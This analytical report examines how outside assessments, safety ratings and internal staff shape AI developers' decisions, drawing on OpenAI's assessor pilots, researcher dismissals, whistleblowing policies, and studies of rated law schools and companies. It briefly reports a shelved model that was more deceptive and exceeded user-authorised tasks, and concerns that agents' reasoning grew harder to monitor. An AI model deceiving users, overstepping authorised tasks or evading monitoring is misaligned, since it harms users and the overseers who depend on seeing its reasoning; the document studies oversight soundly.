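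Transluce accepts nothing from OpenAI except computing power, equipment and desks, and METR has a similar policy. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor whose findings go mainly to the AI company's own engineers is closer to a consultant than an auditor. That work could still make the models safer, perhaps more directly than a published report would.

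### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics think this breaks Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

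These limits matter because an assessor often doesn't know what to ask for. Von Arx argues that employees "help you find your blind spots". Someone who can read only the documents on an agreed list is unlikely to discover that an important one is missing. The requirement to involve OpenAI also removes much of the protection for a worried employee, who might hesitate to speak once the company knows about the meeting. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation.

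OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says that assessors are getting deep access to the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. The company adds that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Its caution is partly justified. A developer that gives outsiders full access to its systems also exposes its trade secrets and its customers' data, and a thief who compromised one assessor might reach all of it.

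The assessors argue that limited access now is worth having and may lead to more. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which he says nobody forced OpenAI to make, but judges that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends that assessments run continuously and that assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months. It also recommends that the assessments cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots address alignment and monitoring fairly well, but none of the four assignments is mainly about permissions. The two with announced lengths end after six weeks and four months.

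The dispute had already reached one of the assessments by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from determining whether models might act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. An inconclusive report would put little pressure on OpenAI, and careless readers could mistake it for a finding that the models are safe. Apollo's right to explain the limits is useful because it lets the public hear about the problem months before the pilot is due to end.

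### The model that OpenAI shelved

The clearest decision at level 4 in this period came before any of the OpenAI pilots had begun. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

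OpenAI shelved a planned flagship model on safety grounds despite strong competition, which is important evidence that safety rules can stop a release. The company and the press attributed the decision to internal tests, and no report credits METR, any other outside body or a safety grade.

Outsiders could still have influenced the decision indirectly. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet OpenAI's standards, and OpenAI had made its alignment requirements stricter after the Hugging Face accident. If the model failed one of the stricter requirements, whatever led OpenAI to adopt that requirement also helped to stop the release. The most likely cause is the accident itself, though the investigators may have contributed by showing how the agents had reasoned. To find out whether outsiders had any influence, a researcher would need to know which test the model failed, whether it would have passed under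 the old rules, and who proposed the change.

The decision may also have been a closer call than it looks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the model seems to have left the company without a new flagship for weeks rather than a year. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and businesses that hand work to AI agents would have noticed.

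## How safety staff inside AI companies gain and lose leverage

A warning from an outside assessor changes a launch only if someone inside the company acts on it. Safety staff are the most likely to act, but they seldom make the final decision. They therefore need ways to make warnings hard to ignore, and outside scrutiny can provide some. So far, staff have won published policies and political attention more often than changes to what their companies build or release. Nobody has documented a case in which safety staff used a rating to delay a model.

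### What staff have told interviewers

The main interview studies are older than most of today's safety frameworks. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, a field then mostly concerned with harms such as discrimination. Interviewees said companies reacted to harm after it happened, and that damaging press coverage was among the strongest reasons for acting. A scandal could therefore get staff a hearing they had not had before, though they could not choose its timing or subject.

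In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that companies' ethics policies were decoupled from their product work. Launch dates took priority over ethics, which was hard to express in the metrics that companies used to reward teams. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Individuals therefore took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from a marginalised background.

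An outside grade might help with the problem over metrics, because managers can set a target for improving a grade such as a D+. They may then want only a better grade, which is the multitask problem again. Neither study looked at ratings, so this is a guess about how safety staff would use one.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thinner. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI developers. Many did not know or understand their company's system for reporting concerns, according to *AI Companies*, the text of a campaign AIWI began in July 2025. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on whistleblowing. AIWI was campaigning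 on this subject and gives no sample size or percentages, so its findings show that such fears exist but not how common they are. There seems to be no published survey of safety staff at the large developers on whether ratings help them in internal arguments.

### Authority, information and written promises

Staff with formal authority over a release have the clearest leverage. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that failed safety tests can stop a launch, but outsiders don't know whether the safety staff could have blocked it if managers had wanted to go ahead. No AI safety team is publicly known to have blocked a launch against managers' wishes.

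Safety staff also lose such authority when they lose their jobs, so a company can cut a reviewer's post instead of overruling the reviewer. When Meta cut staff in October 2025, reports suggested that safety and privacy workers were heavily affected, particularly those who reviewed projects for risks, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article from Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

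Safety staff often see a bad test result before anyone else, which gives them some control over who hears of it. They can report it in writing to senior managers or publish it as research, and some go to a journalist. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that on 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. Eight days later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI written questions on the same subject, including whether technical changes to Astra would make the reasoning of its agents harder to oversee. Information that gets out can evidently reach a legislator within days, though there is no public sign that the questions changed the model.

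Companies can remove this leverage by controlling what staff publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained more say over what could be published. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. The economist Tom Cunningham made a similar complaint when he left the company, calling the research team a "de facto advocacy arm", according to a WIRED report cited by Windows Central. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, rejected the criticism in an internal memo. Kokotajlo and Cunningham both left unhappy, but they described the same mechanism independently, which makes their complaints a little more credible.

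A written promise helps safety staff because it turns a disagreement about risk into a question of compliance. An employee who objects to a reckless launch by pointing to the sentence in the safety framework that forbids it raises a problem for the company's lawyers too. The most useful indirect help raters can give staff is probably to press companies for precise commitments. Staff lose some of this leverage when companies retreat from pause commitments. Anthropic's staff could once cite an unconditional promise to pause, but now they would first have to argue about what competitors are doing.

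No current employee is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model by citing a framework. In the nearest case, three safety researchers publicly urged OpenAI, which had just dismissed them, to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. That was in October 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors the next month, though it might well have done so anyway because of the White House Accord.

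### Allies outside the safety team

Managers find it harder to attribute a warning to one colleague's anxiety when outside experts have reached the same conclusion. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three dismissed researchers, had tried to build this kind of agreement. In their open letter about the dismissals, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they recall starting a position paper with authors from across the industry before they joined OpenAI. The paper argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can check what a model is trying to do. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had commitments to preserve this ability, and Balesni was working on them with other companies.

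So a view that the researchers shared with outsiders had become company policy. This was a level 2 change, whether or not their paper caused it. The policy did not determine how OpenAI built its models. The researchers write that the ability to monitor Astra-class models had dropped and that Korbak had worked on finding out why. Blumenthal's office also told OpenAI that the company had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor.

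Staff can also act together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation for speaking about serious risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside their companies.

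Two years later, many more staff signed a letter, but they asked much less of their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, had 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies by the end of that month. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government only to support international work on ways of pacing this research. They did not ask it to order a slowdown, or ask any company to slow down.

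The signatories included several people a staff petition would normally target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google's vice president for AI safety. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 signatories worked at OpenAI, about a third of the total if both counts date from the same time. Because senior leaders signed too, junior researchers ran little risk by signing, but the letter also gave staff little leverage over management, which already agreed with it.

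The signatories say each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If rivals waited at the same time, each would lose less ground by delaying. Some signatories wanted companies to start without the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented in favour of labs voluntarily designing mechanisms to coordinate a delay.

A joint slowdown carries legal risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) reports a suit that accuses the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate one. The allegation is unproven, but it gives cautious company lawyers a reason to resist any joint pause that the government has not arranged. The letter has no documented effect on any particular training run or release.

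### The threat to leave

A developer that depends on a few hundred hard-to-replace people should take a threat to resign seriously, but the clearest case in the industry went against the people most worried about safety. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. According to Fortune, three board members who focused on the safety of highly capable AI lost their seats. The threat worked because almost everyone joined it, and most of them wanted the company to carry on as before. There are far fewer safety staff, and no AI company is known to have changed a release because they threatened to leave.

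Resignations have had more effect outside the companies than within them. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that other American lawmakers also called for new rules.

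Four days after the posts, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Amodei had signed the July letter, so he held this opinion before Coxon resigned. The resignation can at most have affected when and how forcefully he expressed it.

An employee who resigns also loses leverage inside the company. After resigning, Coxon could no longer object in a meeting or see the next test result, and Anthropic had one fewer critic on staff. A safety team that loses its most worried members this way may become easier for managers to overrule.

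### What the law protects

Several older laws protect some AI workers. The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive covers people who report breaches of EU law, and American securities law covers those who report financial irregularities. But Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that a catastrophic risk may not fit the categories ordinary whistleblower laws cover. A company could prepare to release a very dangerous model without breaking any rule.

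California's Senate Bill 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has forbidden developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who have reasonable cause to report either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, which includes failing to follow the company's own safety framework. A catastrophic risk roughly means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who files one.

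SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who finds a danger may not be covered. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined "employee" more broadly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. The protection also applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or to outside assessors such as METR.

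A lawsuit filed by a former xAI engineer in a California court in June 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of legal protection for staff who raise safety concerns at a leading developer. The engineer claims that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. These are one side's claims. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If he wins, the case will show that the law can compensate someone fired for raising concerns, but not that the company took those concerns into account.

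### One demand from start to finish

The campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies is the best-documented case of a staff demand that became part of a rating. These policies set out how employees can report wrongdoing or danger, what protection they get, and who investigates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | A row breaks out over OpenAI's requirement that departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares |
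| July 2024 | Insiders object that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seem to require permission before staff talk to regulators |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its policy |
| December 2024 | The first AI Safety Index appears |
| July 2025 | The second index finds a full public policy only at OpenAI, and AIWI starts its campaign |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| Early December 2025 | The third index reports that Anthropic plans to share more about its policy soon |
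| By 18 December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a partial policy |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| Later in 2026 | OpenAI revises its policy |

The index, the campaign and SB 53 could not have caused OpenAI to first publish its policy on raising concerns, because all three came later. The scandal is the obvious explanation, since OpenAI stood accused of using contracts to keep people quiet and a public policy directly answered that charge. The policy was not an especially strong answer, though. Transformer found it general and short on specific guarantees, and pointed out that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

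Anthropic's publication is harder to explain. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute classed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had made public as fragments. AIWI cited that finding in its campaign the same month, and more than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees. This is a documented way for a rating to reach a company, since campaigners used it as evidence and urged employees to raise the question with their managers. After AIWI asked one company's employees whether they supported such reporting channels, the company sent a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

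The Future of Life Institute reported in the December edition of its index that Anthropic had no public policy but had said in the index's survey that it planned to share more "in the near future". Anthropic published its policy within weeks. The company may already have decided to do so before it answered the survey. Still, once a company has told a rater what it plans to do, it has to explain itself at the next edition if it hasn't done it.

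AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems too generous about regulators, because SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later. It required large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to tell the relevant staff about their rights. The law gave Anthropic a reason to have its procedures in order by the end of December, but it did not require companies to publish them, whereas the index and the campaign had both called for publication.

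The other companies' records make it harder to credit the index. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced the same index, campaign and law, but none had published a full policy by mid-December 2025. Scandals had not led Google or Meta to publish one either. Google had fought publicly with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, and Meta with its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom it had barred from promoting her book about the company.

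I expect this kind of outside pressure to work mainly on companies that have something to lose by refusing, as Anthropic does because it markets itself as the careful developer. The index and the campaign probably helped turn an internal procedure there into a public one. OpenAI's later revision suggests that rivalry also matters. The Information described the revision as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic and wrote that it could push other companies to follow, although new legal duties had also given OpenAI a reason to revise.

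Staff gained modestly from Anthropic's published reporting policy. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies the company had not published. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the executive in charge of the framework (then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder), or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. The policy also seems to let outside research partners and evaluators use the channel, which could help an assessor who sees a breach.

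Using a reporting channel can also be risky. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that about three-quarters of people who won whistleblower awards had first raised the matter internally, compared with 95% of people in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't show how likely retaliation is. Part of the gap is also expected, because an employer can't easily punish someone for complaining if it doesn't know they complained.

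Staff would learn more if companies published how many reports came in, what the company did about them, and how many of the people who made them still work there. In a study of 70 Dutch companies cited by AIWI, 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing cases. None of the six AI companies AIWI followed had done so regularly by December 2025, though Anthropic had committed to monitoring and reviewing its system. Of the four levels of effect, the campaign had achieved new disclosure and some written policy. It is unknown whether anyone has used one of these channels to stop a dangerous decision.

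### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak worked on monitoring models' reasoning and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni tested models for misalignment and also worked on that investigation. Wang helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 1 October, that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures.

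The three replied on 8 October with their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had kept to "the working norms of the time", and that if conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone at the company would have to guess what was allowed. They denied being the source of The Information's story about Astra.

Each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He protested that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter adds that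 he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and other reports. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning its commitment to outside assessment.

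These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak may have been dismissed for how he talked to METR and also have broken a rule on sensitive information, if the rule covered what he told METR. The remaining dispute is over whether the rules were clear beforehand and whether OpenAI would have enforced them as harshly against people with more convenient opinions. OpenAI has not published the details needed to settle either question. Wang's case also fits poorly with the idea that the company was punishing contact with assessors, since the reason she reports does not involve them.

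The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Colleagues could not inspect the evidence, but they could see that METR's contact had lost his job and said it was because of his communication with METR. Someone in that position has to pass on sensitive information, and often has to decide within a day whether the agreement covers a particular log or remark. If a wrong guess can end a career, the safe course is to refer every request to the lawyers and volunteer nothing, which leaves the assessor with only what it knew to ask for.

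The job of being an assessor's contact had also become more politically exposed. On 9 September, about three weeks before Korbak was dismissed, a letter from Blumenthal's office cited one of his posts on X and asked whether OpenAI, his employer, had refused METR and Redwood Research any information they had requested. There is no evidence that this played a part in his dismissal.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the assessors it signed up in November. The new agreements restricted whom some assessors could talk to, but people on an approved list of contacts at least have written proof that the company told them to talk.

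Protecting the staff who serve as contacts for outside assessors would require few new rules or institutions. A developer could state in writing what its contact may disclose without asking, and promise not to fire them for an honest mistake within that scope. Assessors could insist on the right to tell readers when a company has removed their contact during an assessment. California could add accredited assessors to the people SB 53 allows staff to disclose information to. Without such protections, the employees who do most to make outside scrutiny work depend on their managers' goodwill, especially when an assessment is going badly for the company.

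## Interviews and fieldwork in other rated organisations

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety staff about ratings, but people in law schools, large companies and aid agencies have told researchers how their organisations responded to being rated. Their accounts show that ratings redirected money and, in the law schools, changed some of the schools' most important decisions. Many of these changes did more to improve the score than to help the people the organisation was supposed to serve.

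### American law schools

*Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) uses law schools to study reactivity, the way organisations change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. For their later book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the two sociologists interviewed more than 200 students, deans and other staff about the magazine U.S. News & World Report's annual law school ranking.

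At the time of the book, a school's reputation counted for 40% of its score, its admissions selectivity for 25%, its graduates' success in finding jobs for 20% and its faculty resources for 15%. The magazine measured reputation by surveying academics and practising lawyers. Faculty resources included spending per student and the number of volumes in the library.

Selectivity depends partly on the median score of new students on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Using a median makes some applicants much more valuable than others. Suppose a school has admitted four students with scores of 155, 159, 165 and 170 and has one place left. Its median will be 164 if it takes someone who scored 164, but only 160 if it takes someone who scored 160, however impressive that person is in other ways. The student with 155 could have scored 140 without changing either median.

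Espeland and Sauder found that schools felt pressure to choose applicants with higher test scores over those with other strengths. Admissions officers tried to balance the diversity of the class against the school's rank. *Review of Engines of anxiety* (VanZandt, 2017) reports that some schools also gamed the numbers by poaching students from other schools, steering students into part-time programmes, or encouraging people to apply in order to reject them and look more selective.

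The ranking also led many schools to move resources from counselling students and building contacts with employers to finding out where their graduates were working. VanZandt writes that staff who had joined to give career advice spent much of their time tracking people down, like private investigators. This is an example of the multitask problem, because the measured part of the job took time from the part that helped students.

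Careers offices now mattered more to deans, but their staff often became scapegoats when a school's rank fell. One staff member told the researchers that her school had fired her the day before because it had dropped two places. Tiny differences in the statistics can move a school that far, so the drop may have been random variation.

The ranking had this much power because prospective students relied on it when choosing where to apply, and law firms used it to screen job candidates. It was partly self-confirming, since a high rank helped graduates find jobs and those jobs helped the school's rank. A school couldn't avoid being ranked by withholding its data, because the magazine would estimate the missing figures. VanZandt, a law professor, thinks the school would probably fall in the ranking as a result.

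Espeland and Sauder interviewed only 33 faculty members, and they interviewed people at top-tier schools twice as often as people at bottom-tier schools, who may have reacted differently. They also had no unranked law schools for comparison, because the magazine covered every law school. Staff may have blamed the ranking for some changes that tighter budgets or a worse job market would have caused anyway. But it is hard to explain without the ranking why schools encouraged people to apply in order to reject them.

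### Managers who use ratings to win resources

Large companies receive ratings of their environmental and social conduct, mostly from agencies that sell the ratings to investors. *The Politics of Reactivity* (Slager and Gond, 2022) draws on 63 interviews with 75 managers who dealt with these ratings at 60 multinational companies. In one of the two rounds of interviews, the questions did not originally mention ratings, but most of the managers brought them up anyway, usually to complain about them.

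Some of this was grumbling among colleagues that led to nothing. Other managers contested their scores, telling an agency that its data were wrong or that it had compared their company with the wrong industry. Many cherry-picked, answering only certain raters or publicising only flattering results. But managers also used ratings inside their own companies to gain money, attention or status. Slager and Gond call this microstatactivism, from "statistics" and "activism".

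Their clearest example is a company that lost its place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which admitted only the top scorers in each industry. The manager responsible said the board and the owners took the loss "incredibly personally". They promised whatever resources were needed to get back in and called doing so "the highest priority".

This is good evidence that a bad rating can get a company's leaders to listen to an insider, but weaker evidence that the company's conduct improved. The manager recalls permission to "use whatever name you need to get the information", which sounds like help with collecting data for the rater. The board may also have paid for better environmental or social practices, but the manager doesn't mention any.

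Good ratings were useful too. One manager described them as one of the only ways to show board members that spending on social responsibility was worthwhile. Slager and Gond conclude that high and low scores are equally useful to managers who want to advance this work, because they can use a low score to ask for more money and a high one to protect the budget they have. If a high score prevents a budget cut, an outsider comparing the two years would see no change and could conclude that the rating had no effect.

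At 34 of the 60 companies, someone reported directly to the chief executive or the board on how the company had scored. Some managers also had a favourable ranking written into their personal performance targets. This gives managers a strong reason to raise the score and to ask for money to do it, but less reason to spend time on anything the agency doesn't count.

Slager and Gond usually spoke to one manager per company, the one responsible for dealing with raters. These managers have an interest in describing themselves as skilful reformers, and a finance director might have remembered the same budget increase differently. Every company in the sample had also been rated at some point, and the agencies considered none of them laggards. The interviews therefore show that managers use ratings to ask for resources and sometimes get them, but not how often they succeed.

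### When answering the rater becomes the job

The same managers described how much work the ratings created. An energy company in Europe was about to spend two full months answering a single agency. Its manager called the process a "gigantic pain", but also "an extraordinary stimulus" for the company's policies, because a supportive board wanted to stay ahead of competitors. The ratings helped the manager get the board's attention.

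The workload grew as the number of raters increased. Slager and Gond cite an estimate that there were more than 600 such ratings worldwide by 2019. A manager at another company said that a few corporate responsibility managers together in a pub would end up ranting about how much time the ratings took and how little they got in return.

One North American retailer decided that the ratings had become a distraction. It put less effort into answering rating agencies and more into its social responsibility programmes, replying only to the raters it considered professional and referring the others to its website. If the company was right about the trade-off, its scores could have fallen while its programmes improved. A manager at a second company warned that it might stop answering the most demanding agencies, and the company later announced that it would no longer take part in some ratings.

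Managers gave several reasons for dismissing raters. Some doubted that anyone used the results. One had asked investors about the Carbon Disclosure Project, a widely respected rating, for 18 years without finding any who used it to make investment decisions. Another said an agency had been about to deduct points because the company had not used a particular word. A defence company thought that analysts assumed all defence companies were bad, and it had threatened legal action several times to get statements removed.

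Some of these complaints are probably excuses, but a rating that gives companies credit for using the right word does measure documents better than conduct. The defence company's manager said that threats of legal action worked at least some of the time, so a published rating may reflect which companies pushed back hardest.

In 45% of the companies, Slager and Gond found managers who both contested ratings and used them to win support internally. This combination was more common at companies with high scores and at companies on which the agencies disagreed. The researchers suggest that managers who rely on a rating to win internal support may also feel more pressure to correct it. Managers also combined grumbling with cherry-picking, which Slager and Gond consider more cynical, in 45% of companies. The two groups can overlap, since a manager could do all of these things.

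### Why some organisations respond and others don't

Law schools became more alike as they competed for rank, but companies seem to respond to ratings quite differently from one another. For *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?*, Clementino and Perkins (2020) interviewed companies operating in Italy and sorted their responses into four types, according to whether a company conforms or resists on each of two dimensions of its behaviour. A company can therefore conform to a rating in one respect and resist it in another, much as the managers in Slager and Gond's study did.

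A company's type depended on whether its managers believed that adjusting to the rating and scoring well would bring material benefits, and that the rating fitted the company's strategy. This helps explain the contrast with law schools. A dean could see applicants choosing by rank, whereas a corporate manager who had never met an investor who used the score had little reason to reorganise anything. In *Reactivity to Sustainability Metrics*, Slager, Gond and Crilly also start from the wide variation among companies, and look for its causes in the companies' motivation and capacity to respond.

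Clementino and Perkins question whether these ratings improve companies' sustainability performance. Interviews can't settle that, and they don't reliably show why a company responded as it did. If a company ignored a rating because it lacked the money to respond, a manager there might later come to believe that the rating never mattered and give that as the reason.

Aid agencies are closer to a case in which a rating worked without much money behind it. The Aid Transparency Index scores governments and international bodies on how much they publish about the aid they give. Its publisher, a campaign group called Publish What You Fund, has no power over any of them. In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) studied how the index nevertheless influenced them. Their evidence included statistics and interviews with 465 people involved in aid in seven countries, as Weaver explains in Publish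 What You Fund's *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*

The index gained what Honig and Weaver call symbolic and normative power by setting clear indicators and benchmarks for what an open donor should publish. They trace its authority to its independence and to its work with donors and outside reviewers to build and check the ratings. A reform-minded official in a reluctant agency could point to this outside standard, and a director would find it harder to call the standard unfair if the agency had a chance to correct its own score.

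Even so, Honig and Weaver found wide differences in how agencies responded. The changes were in what agencies disclosed (level 1 of the four levels of effect), and publishing more about a project doesn't by itself make the project work. In 2020 the index covered 47 donors on 35 indicators, and in *The promise*, Weaver (2020) was still calling for more support so the index could help bring about better and more accountable aid. The summary of the research appears on the rater's own website, though Weaver acknowledged there that the index's method has limits.

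### When a rating helps an insider

The corporate managers and aid officials were doing what management researchers call issue selling. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford examined how middle managers get senior managers' attention for a problem. Senior managers can focus on only a few problems at a time, so each problem competes with the others. Managers raising a problem have to decide how to describe it, whom to recruit as an ally, and whether to bring it up in a meeting or in private. They also risk their credibility, because superiors who consider the problem trivial may be less willing to listen the next time.

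Dutton and Ashford's article is theoretical and isn't about ratings, but a rating can make several of these steps easier. It describes the problem in a form that busy people understand, and it reduces the risk to the person who raises it, since the criticism came from someone else. Together, the theory and the interviews suggest that a rating helps an insider most if it identifies a specific gap, shows which rival does better, reaches a senior person who will take charge of the problem, and calls for a remedy the organisation can afford.

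A rating that identifies a specific gap shows people what to work on. A manager in Slager and Gond's study described comparing the company's points on each criterion with those of similar companies, then picking an area to improve. An overall grade of C+ would not have made that comparison possible. Naming a competitor that has already met the standard also answers the objection that it is unrealistic.

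A senior owner matters because the managers who answer questionnaires rarely control other departments. The manager whose board wanted to rejoin the Dow Jones index could use the directors' names to get information from colleagues. The cost of fixing a gap matters just as much. One company kept its employment data in 55 systems in different countries, and when raters asked for worldwide figures, it gave them figures for its home country only. The gap was specific, but closing it would have cost more than the company thought a better score was worth.

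Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 fits this pattern well. The AI Safety Index had identified a specific missing document, and OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had already published one. The executive in charge of Anthropic's safety framework was an obvious person to take responsibility, and publishing an internal procedure costs little. Conditions were nearly the opposite for the pause commitments. All four leading developers loosened theirs, so staff at one company could not point to a close rival that had held firm, and keeping such a promise can mean holding back a very valuable product.

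The fit between the four conditions and what happened is partly hindsight, and the conditions make a response more likely without guaranteeing one. Google DeepMind and Meta had the same gap, the same rival and an equally easy remedy, but did not follow suit at the time. They may have lacked a senior person who wanted the change, or they may have cared less about the grade.

### How far AI developers resemble these organisations

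Filling in questionnaires is a burden for AI developers too. The people who understand a company's safety tests often have to answer the questions about them, and at a small developer they may have no one to delegate to. One company declined to take part in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index because its team was too busy, which is the same complaint the corporate responsibility managers made. The Future of Life Institute probably helped safety staff by cutting its survey by more than half.

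Developers can also cherry-pick ratings, as the multinationals do and law schools mostly couldn't. OpenAI scored 83% on its White House commitments but 35 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. IBM can advertise its 95 for transparency without mentioning safety grades, because the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. If a safety researcher cites a bad score in a meeting, colleagues may therefore reply with a better one. This is a reason for raters to agree on a few central indicators, even if they still disagree about overall grades.

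Mistral's objection that the AI Safety Index penalises open models is the kind of complaint companies make when a rater puts them in the wrong category. Raters can make such complaints harder to sustain by letting companies and outside reviewers check their work, as the aid index does. The Transparency Index already sends companies their scores for correction. The AI Safety Index has outside reviewers, but its publisher campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which gives a hostile manager an easy reason to dismiss a low grade.

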